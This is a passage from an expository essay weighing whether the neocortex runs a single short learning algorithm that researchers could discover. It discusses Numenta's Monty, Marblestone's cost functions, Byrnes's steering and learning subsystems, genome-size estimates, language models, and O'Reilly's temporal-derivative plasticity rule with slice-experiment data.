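Monty most closely resembles methods from robotics. The FAQ acknowledges deep connections with particle filters, which track many guesses about a robot's position and drop those that stop fitting the evidence, and with methods that let a robot map a building while finding its way through it. Leadholm and colleagues cite a group that used a particle filter in 2014 to recognize objects in a robot's hand. A sceptic could say that engineers had reached much of Monty's design without studying the cortex. The project takes the resemblance as a sign that evolution and engineers faced the same problem and found similar answers. Either way, the resemblance makes it difficult to tell how much of Monty's design came from the brain.

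The simplest excuse is a lack of resources. Numenta listed 20 employees in November 2024, and the non-profit began with seven, while the companies that train the largest neural networks spend many billions of dollars a year. A group that small can't test many designs, and it would be unfair to expect Monty to compete with those networks on every task. But the excuse is weaker the more strongly one believes that the algorithm is discoverable. If it were short and the anatomy gave clear evidence of how it works, a small team with good ideas should have been able to find it and show, in a small demonstration, that it worked on more than one kind of problem.

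## Whether a uniform cortex implies a short algorithm that people could find

Hawkins's slow progress does not settle how much there was to find. Even if every area of the cortex follows one learning rule, a working mind would still need settings that suit each area, a plan of which areas connect, signals that mark some outcomes as better than others, and years of experience. Someone who knew the rule exactly could therefore still be far from building anything that learns to talk.

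### One learning rule with many goals

In 2016 emails with Karnofsky, Marblestone described a third possibility besides operational uniformity and a common learning rule. Cortical areas might share only a communication interface, a standard way of passing signals, with specialized circuits and learning rules inside each area. He thought a shared interface was the most plausible of the three and operational uniformity the least. A shared interface could also mislead anatomists, because areas whose fibres arrive and leave through much the same layers will look alike under the microscope even if they learn differently.

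Marblestone was then working on an essay that assumed a powerful common learning rule and looked elsewhere for the source of the brain's diversity. His candidate for the rule was a biological equivalent of backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all modern neural networks. Backpropagation starts from the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each connection contributed. Each connection then changes in the direction that reduces the error:

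$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial w}$$

Here *w* is the strength of a connection and *η* sets the size of the step. *C* is the cost, which measures how badly the network is doing, but the formula doesn't specify how to calculate it. For example, a cell's output might be *w* times the brightness of a spot of light. If the cost is the squared gap between that output and the brightness a moment later, and the spot usually keeps nine-tenths of its brightness, *w* settles near 0.9 and the cell predicts light. If the cost is instead the squared gap between the output and a signal for sweet taste, which is on average a fifth as strong as the light, *w* settles near 0.2 and the cell predicts sweet taste, although the input and the rule are the same.

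Marblestone suggested that the brain generates many such cost functions internally and uses them to train different networks for different jobs. He compared cortical areas to hands and feet, which grow from related genetic programmes that have diverged. The differences between areas, many too fine for current brain maps to show, might specify what each area learns to do.

On this account, researchers could prove the one-algorithm hypothesis and still have most of the specification left to write, because the rule fits on one line and the list of cost functions might be very long. This did not worry Marblestone much, and he would still call 20 or 30 basic processes a small number, since researchers could hope to understand all of them and how they interact. But researchers are much less likely to get all 20 processes right than to get one right. If they had a 90 per cent chance of getting each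 one right, independently of the others, their chance of getting all 20 right would be about 12 per cent.

### Byrnes's learner and its teacher

Steven Byrnes, who once tried to explain all ten of Marcus's computations with one algorithm, also gives a large role to structures outside the cortex. In *Two subsystems*, part of a series on the safety of brain-like AI that he last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. A part that learns from scratch produces useless output early in life and becomes useful only through learning. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume learns this way, including the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum, and he calls these parts together the Learning Subsystem.

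The rest is the Steering Subsystem, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, body temperature and other basic needs. Byrnes thinks the genome specifies this subsystem's circuits directly. He compares them to the part of a tax program that lists which form goes with which state. The brain's list includes which muscles to contract in vomiting and when to raise goosebumps. A programmer couldn't shorten such a list much by finding a general principle, because the entries are mostly unrelated.

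The Steering Subsystem also sends the cortex rewards and other training signals. In an example Byrnes admits is oversimplified, a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, and a person's might reward high social status. Two similar learners would then acquire very different skills, much as one machine-learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on its reward signal and data.

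To send such signals, the Steering Subsystem needs its own senses. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is often a swooping bird. On Byrnes's account, the genome can't connect the escape response to bird-detecting cells in the visual cortex, because cells there come to detect birds only through learning, and nothing fixes in advance which cells will do so. Instead, the genome builds a crude detector directly in the superior colliculus.

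This explains the mouse's escape but makes human social desires, the puzzle that troubled Sutskever, harder to explain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay that develops Marblestone's idea of many costs, describes Byrnes's answer. He proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for laughter. An assessor begins with inputs from many cortical cells, then keeps those that help it predict the signal and weakens the rest. A baby might first laugh at tickling, which combines a hint of danger with safety. The laughter assessor would then learn which cortical patterns tend to come before laughter, and later respond to a joke. The genome wouldn't need to specify where in the cortex the idea of a joke would end up.

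The proposal is untested in its details, but it shows how a short mechanism can do a job that seems to need a long list of addresses. It still needs a list of signals, since Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of assessors, each with its own signal to predict. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, cited in Asterisk, found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits the idea that most of the genome's detailed instructions are for these regions, although a count of cell types is only a rough guide to how much the genome has to specify. Volume is a worse guide, because the learning part could fill 90 per cent of the brain and still need far fewer instructions than the steering part.

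Engineers may not need to reproduce every innate human drive. Byrnes separates the drives that general intelligence requires from those that merely make people human. Curiosity is probably required, at least early in training, and a pull towards human faces and speech may be too. Without that pull, he suggests, a curious learner might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. He considers social instincts such as guilt and sympathy unnecessary for general intelligence, because some sociopaths lack them and still understand the world well. A machine that could learn anything a person can might therefore have a much shorter specification than one that also shared human motivations. Byrnes considers this dangerous, because engineers could leave out the instincts that make people care about one another.

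He also thinks the Learning Subsystem has an innate architecture and innate hyperparameters, the settings that control how it learns. The starting layout can differ from area to area, even though the connection strengths begin at random, so his view is less extreme than the phrase "learning from scratch" suggests.

### What the size of the genome can show

Many people who expect a short algorithm point out that the genome is small. Michael Nielsen does the calculation in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and describing each one with ten numbers would take roughly 70 quadrillion bits. As Cannell also argued, the genome can't hold a list that long, so it has to specify a general plan.

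Nielsen then estimates how much information separates a human brain from a chimpanzee's. The two genomes differ at about 125 million positions, and each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to specify. That makes 250 million bits. He assumes that half of them, 125 million bits, concern the brain. This is about as much information as 25 million words of English, which no single person could understand, though a group of specialists perhaps could.

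Those 125 million bits describe changes to an existing brain. They are like a list of edits to a program, which can be short even when the program is very long. Nielsen concedes that the key to intelligence may lie in what humans and chimpanzees share, but guesses that the most interesting principles lie in the difference. A common cortical algorithm seems more likely to be part of what they share, because chimpanzees and mice also have a neocortex and would presumably run it.

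The size of the whole genome limits how much genetic information can specify the brain. Three billion letters at two bits each make 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A thousand-line program with 40 characters a line takes up about 40 kilobytes, so the genome has room for almost 19,000 such programs. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the amount available to specify it could be far smaller. But the genome's size by itself rules out only a brain with every connection written down, and the algorithm could still be anywhere from a page to many books long.

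The genome also relies on the cell that reads it. A gene lists the order of a protein's building blocks, and the resulting chain folds into shape through chemistry, without further instructions. An engineer copying the brain might have to specify some of what chemistry supplies, or might find a simpler substitute.

Nielsen thinks the rewired ferrets suggest that learning in different cortical areas follows common principles, but he calls them limited evidence because the behavioural tests were crude. He cites the specialized regions that seem to sit in similar places in everyone as evidence against a simple algorithm. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, concluded from such regions that intelligence comes from a vast diversity of mechanisms and that no single principle explains it. Nielsen replies that planets and comets also move very differently, yet gravity accounts for both. His analogy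 shows that diversity doesn't rule out a common principle, but it gives no reason to expect one.

He admits to a prejudice in favour of a simple algorithm, mainly because optimists try more things. Yet he doesn't believe that anyone will find a program of up to a thousand lines that produces intelligence. He recommends working as though one existed, hoping this will lead to a longer program that succeeds. So he hopes that people will find an algorithm but doesn't expect it to be very short, whereas most people who cite the genome don't separate whether an algorithm is short from whether people could find it.

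### A table of 4 kilobytes

The wiring between cortical areas shows that a compact description can still be hard to discover. Suppose the cortex has 180 areas, the number that one widely used map gives for each human hemisphere. Each area could send fibres to any of the other 179, so there are 180 × 179 = 32,220 possible one-way links. Recording whether each link exists would take one bit per link, or about 4 kilobytes in total. Recording each link's strength with four more bits would add about 16 kilobytes, and ten two-byte settings for each area would add less than 4. Everything that varies between areas would then fit in about 24 kilobytes, far less than a phone uses to store a photograph.

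But the table of links is not easy to find just because it is short. There are 2<sup>32,220</sup> ways to fill in that table alone, a number with 9,700 digits. A computer that had tested a billion tables a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> of them, a negligible fraction of the total.

Nobody would search like that. The difficulty depends mostly on whether a partly correct table works partly well. If each link helped or harmed on its own, and a researcher could measure the effect, switching every link once would settle the whole table in 32,220 tests. If the cortex learned nothing until every link was right, the researcher could only guess. The table would take up 4 kilobytes in either case, so its size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to find.

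Real brains seem to be closer to the forgiving case. The ferrets whose auditory cortex received signals from the eye could still see with it, though less sharply, so a large change in the wiring didn't stop the cortex from learning. Many different tables would probably work. Evolution must also have reached the human table through a series of brains that each worked well enough for the animal to survive. But that took hundreds of millions of years and a great many animals, and an engineer might need a long and expensive training run to judge one table.

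The engineer could also copy the table from a brain. In animals, anatomists can inject dyes to trace connections one at a time. In living people, they depend largely on diffusion scans, which don't show which way the signals travel. Even so, the wiring is probably easier to copy than the learning rule, because fibres stay visible in dead tissue, while researchers have to infer the rule from how synapses change.

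By the same arithmetic, a learning rule of 1,000 bits would be about as long as one sentence, but there would be 2<sup>1,000</sup> candidates of that length. Researchers can find the rule only if they can tell when they are getting closer.

### What trained networks show about learning

Deep learning provides the best evidence that a short training rule can produce a wide range of abilities. Language models write prose and computer code, answer questions about images and solve hard problems in mathematics. Most of them share one architecture, the transformer, and get most of their knowledge by predicting the next piece of a sequence. The loss, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next. If it gave the right word one chance in eight, the loss is 3 bits. If training raises that to one in two, the loss falls to 1 bit.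 Code and equations are already sequences of symbols, and a model can take in an image as a sequence of patches.

Earlier systems such as AlphaGo each learned one kind of task. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that language models also had a specific purpose but that "the mechanism & scale of that training did something new". He thinks the resulting generality already amounts to AGI. Many researchers would disagree about the label, but the models' breadth is hard to deny, and it is strong evidence against the view that language, vision and mathematics each need their own learning method.

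The scale Sloan mentions matters as much as the mechanism. A short rule did little until companies ran it with enormous amounts of data and computation. The data also came from people. Text contains conclusions that people had already reached, in words they had already invented, so a model trained on it doesn't have to discover objects, numbers or other minds from raw sensation. A child has teachers too, but must first learn to understand them. The success of language models therefore shows that a simple rule can absorb a great deal of human knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the same rule would learn as much from only what a baby sees and hears.

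Later stages of training have also become more varied. After training models to predict text, developers now reward them for correct answers, working code and helpful replies. This is close to Marblestone's suggestion that the brain uses one general method to optimize many cost functions. This variety also makes the full recipe for a current model longer than its central rule.

None of this shows that the cortex uses one algorithm. Neuroscientists disagree about how much the networks resemble brains. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025) interviews Martin Schrimpf, who thinks artificial networks can show activity "reasonably consistent with the brain" and can mimic human behaviour. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, calls their workings "so un-brain-like", noting their simplified neurons and training that is very different from how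 children learn. It reports that many scientists take the humanlike output of such different systems as a sign that the biological details don't matter.

If the details of a learning algorithm don't matter, an algorithm's success at a task doesn't show that the cortex uses the same one. Zhu argued that deep learning makes the one-algorithm hypothesis more plausible, but testing whether the cortex learns this way still requires evidence from the cortex itself.

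### Whether anyone still needs the cortical algorithm

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, so he doesn't think they have made the search unnecessary. His main evidence is the cortex, which he calls a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random values. He says people invented farming, science and rockets with the same basic brain design, whereas developers use huge amounts of computation and engineering work to get new abilities out of language models.

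His standard for AGI is a system that could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help. He expects that language models will never manage this, even with further training, but he doesn't defend that belief in the essay. He guesses that a brain-like system could learn to do such things from scratch on something like one consumer graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation used to train the language models of 2022. He thinks that once such a system did anything impressive, it might take no more than 30 person-years of further work to make it superintelligent.

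One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points to simple ideas that arrived late, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might have a short proof that people have failed to find despite a million-dollar prize. These examples support his point that short things can be hard to find, but they also weaken any hope of finding this algorithm soon. He is accordingly vague about timing, suggesting 5 to 25 years for AGI.

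A short algorithm is not enough to support Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years. A reader of the essay replied that the core of modern language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet reaching the present models took many years of research. Developers had to find out which data to use, how to keep training stable and how large to make the networks. A team with only the cortex's learning rule would also have to redo some of the work evolution did in adjusting the cortex's settings, its wiring and the signals from the Steering Subsystem. This weakens a reply Byrnes might make, that the cortex shows a better algorithm needs little such research.

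In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes reasonably argues that understanding the brain well enough to build something similar is a "dramatically easier task" than understanding it fully. He compares the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which an engineer can do without being able to explain what the trained network's units do. Similarly, a builder would need to know the cortex's learning rule and starting layout but could ignore everything a particular adult cortex had learned.

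The opposing position is that engineers already have a good enough learner. A comment on Byrnes's essay quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Asterisk says that modern AI has substantially mastered architectures and learning rules, and that training signals are the neglected part. It refers to the "bitter lesson" that the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew in 2019, that simple general methods with more computation keep beating designs full of handmade detail, including detail copied from brains. The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page summarizes an article arguing that AI's recent success has moved away from neuroscience and will probably continue to.

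These views differ less about the cortex than they seem to. Byrnes and Asterisk both describe a fairly uniform learner steered by innate signals, but they disagree about whether the missing piece is in the learner. People learn language from far fewer words than a language model does, but this does not settle the question. The cortex might have a better learning rule or starting layout, or the brainstem might direct a baby's attention to the most useful examples.

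Future AI results would settle only part of the disagreement. If a scaled-up language model built Byrnes's billion-dollar company, nobody would need the cortical algorithm to reach AGI, but neuroscientists would know no more about the cortex. If such models stopped improving well short of that, it would show that something was missing, but not that the missing thing was short or that it was in the cortex.

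### O'Reilly's account of how the neocortex learns

Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, thinks the two searches lead to the same answer. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026), he argues that the cortex runs an approximation of backpropagation and that only one theory explains how. He says such a theory must describe a general learning method known to scale to human-level intelligence, work with known brain circuits, and explain the chemistry at the synapse. He calls his conclusion deliberately provocative.

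Many neuroscientists have doubted that brains could use backpropagation, because it seems to need separate signals that carry errors backwards. O'Reilly's theory avoids the need for these signals by spreading the calculation over time. The cortex first settles into a state that reflects its prediction, then into one that reflects what actually happened. The change in each cell's activity between the two states approximates the error signal that backpropagation would send it.

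The two states come from the thalamus. Layer 6 cells in many higher cortical areas send many weak signals to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the back of the cortex, and together these signals form a prediction. Certain layer 5 cells in a lower area have a few very strong connections to the same pulvinar cells. When these layer 5 cells fire in bursts, they replace the prediction with a copy of the lower area's activity. The pulvinar sends whichever pattern it holds back to the cortex, where two-way connections spread it between areas. The mediodorsal nucleus, also in the thalamus, does the same for frontal areas. The theory therefore applies one scheme to both V1's neighbours and prefrontal cortex, as the one-algorithm hypothesis requires.

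A synapse then changes according to a short rule:

$$\Delta w = x^{+}y^{+} - x^{-}y^{-}$$

Here *x* is the activity of the sending cell and *y* that of the receiving cell. The minus sign marks the prediction and the plus sign the outcome. Unlike ordinary Hebbian learning, this rule depends only on the change in the two cells' joint activity.

Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested this in slices of mouse brain in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026). They stimulated the fibres leading to a neuron at 25 or 50 pulses a second for 100 milliseconds, then at the same rate or the other one for another 100 milliseconds, and drove the receiving neuron weakly or strongly to match. After ten repetitions, they measured how strongly the neuron responded to a test pulse. In the table, low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2. The Hebbian total multiplies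 the sending and receiving activity in each half, then adds the two products.

| Activity in the two halves | Change under O'Reilly's rule | Hebbian total | Response after 30–35 minutes (before = 1) | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 4 − 1 = +3 | 5 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| High, then low | 1 − 4 = −3 | 5 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| Low throughout | 0 | 2 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| High throughout | 0 | 8 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

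The contrast between rising and falling activity is the strongest result. Both patterns contain the same total activity, yet rising activity strengthened the synapses and falling activity weakened them, so a rule based only on the total can't explain the difference. The evidence that steady high activity has no effect is weaker. The average response was 0.33 higher after rising activity than after steady high activity, but the published errors imply a standard error of about 0.17 for that gap. The gap is therefore slightly less than two standard errors and may be due to chance. Steady activity could also have had a modest effect that a dozen cells were too few to reveal.

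A more basic limitation is that the neurons came from the hippocampus, not the neocortex. O'Reilly's group expects the same rule in both places, but a result in one can't confirm a claim about the other. The chemistry is also unsettled. In the proposed mechanism, two enzymes compete at the synapse, a fast one that strengthens it and a slow one that weakens it. If activity rises from 1 to 2, the fast enzyme soon reflects the 2 while the slow one still reflects something in between, so the synapse strengthens. Jang and colleagues write that the molecular basis of their result is "yet to be determined", which is in tension with O'Reilly's claim that his theory already meets the requirement for a detailed chemical account.

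His first requirement is also less decisive than he suggests. He calls the case for backpropagation nearly open and shut because nothing else trains artificial networks as well. That shows only what engineers have found so far. Evolution might have found a different algorithm, or a cruder one that works because the brain's wiring and training signals compensate for its weaknesses. O'Reilly's own spiking simulations have learned a range of tasks, but he doesn't report that they learn language or vision on the scale of the networks he cites.

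Other groups have rival accounts. In predictive coding, separate cells represent the errors, but O'Reilly thinks the anatomy doesn't support this. According to the University of Oxford, a model by Kevin Nejad, Rui Ponte Costa and colleagues explains the cortex's layers through self-supervised learning, in which a network creates its own training targets from its input. It, too, connects the cortex with modern AI and makes testable predictions. O'Reilly also adds a fast, temporary kind of learning that adjusts the output cells of layer 5 and can link events several seconds apart. Even on his account, then, the cortex would have a few learning mechanisms.

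The theory has developed slowly. O'Reilly derived the central approximation in 1996. *Learning Through Time in the Thalamocortical Loops* (2014) added the loops through the thalamus, and *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020) worked out the pulvinar's role, with an outcome signal about every 100 milliseconds. In the 2026 version, a full cycle of prediction and outcome lasts about 200 milliseconds. Such changes are normal in a theory, but the cycle length should now stay fixed so that experiments can test it.

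The most useful next experiment would repeat the slice test in the neocortex, with matching cells from V1, a motor area and prefrontal cortex. Finding the same pattern in all three areas would be direct evidence for a shared learning rule. Researchers should also change the sending cell's activity while keeping the receiving cell's steady. If the receiving cell stays at 2 and the sending cell rises from 1 to 2, the rule predicts a change of 4 − 2 = +2. Jang and colleagues couldn't test this prediction because they always changed both cells' activity together. Slowing the fast enzyme should reduce or reverse the effect.

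Slices can't show what the rule is for, so researchers would have to silence the layer 5 bursts that carry the outcome to the pulvinar in a living animal, while leaving the rest of the cortex working. The animal should then still perceive familiar things but stop improving its predictions. Finally, a simulation with the same rule throughout, and with differences between areas that the researchers specified beforehand, should learn to see, hear and plan from realistic input.

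If O'Reilly's theory passed these tests, at least one part of the cortical algorithm would be short and discoverable, since the rule fits on a line. Engineers would also have been using a close relative of it since the 1980s. Byrnes's undiscovered core would then have to lie outside the main learning rule, perhaps in the wiring, the fast learning in layer 5 or the signals from the brainstem.
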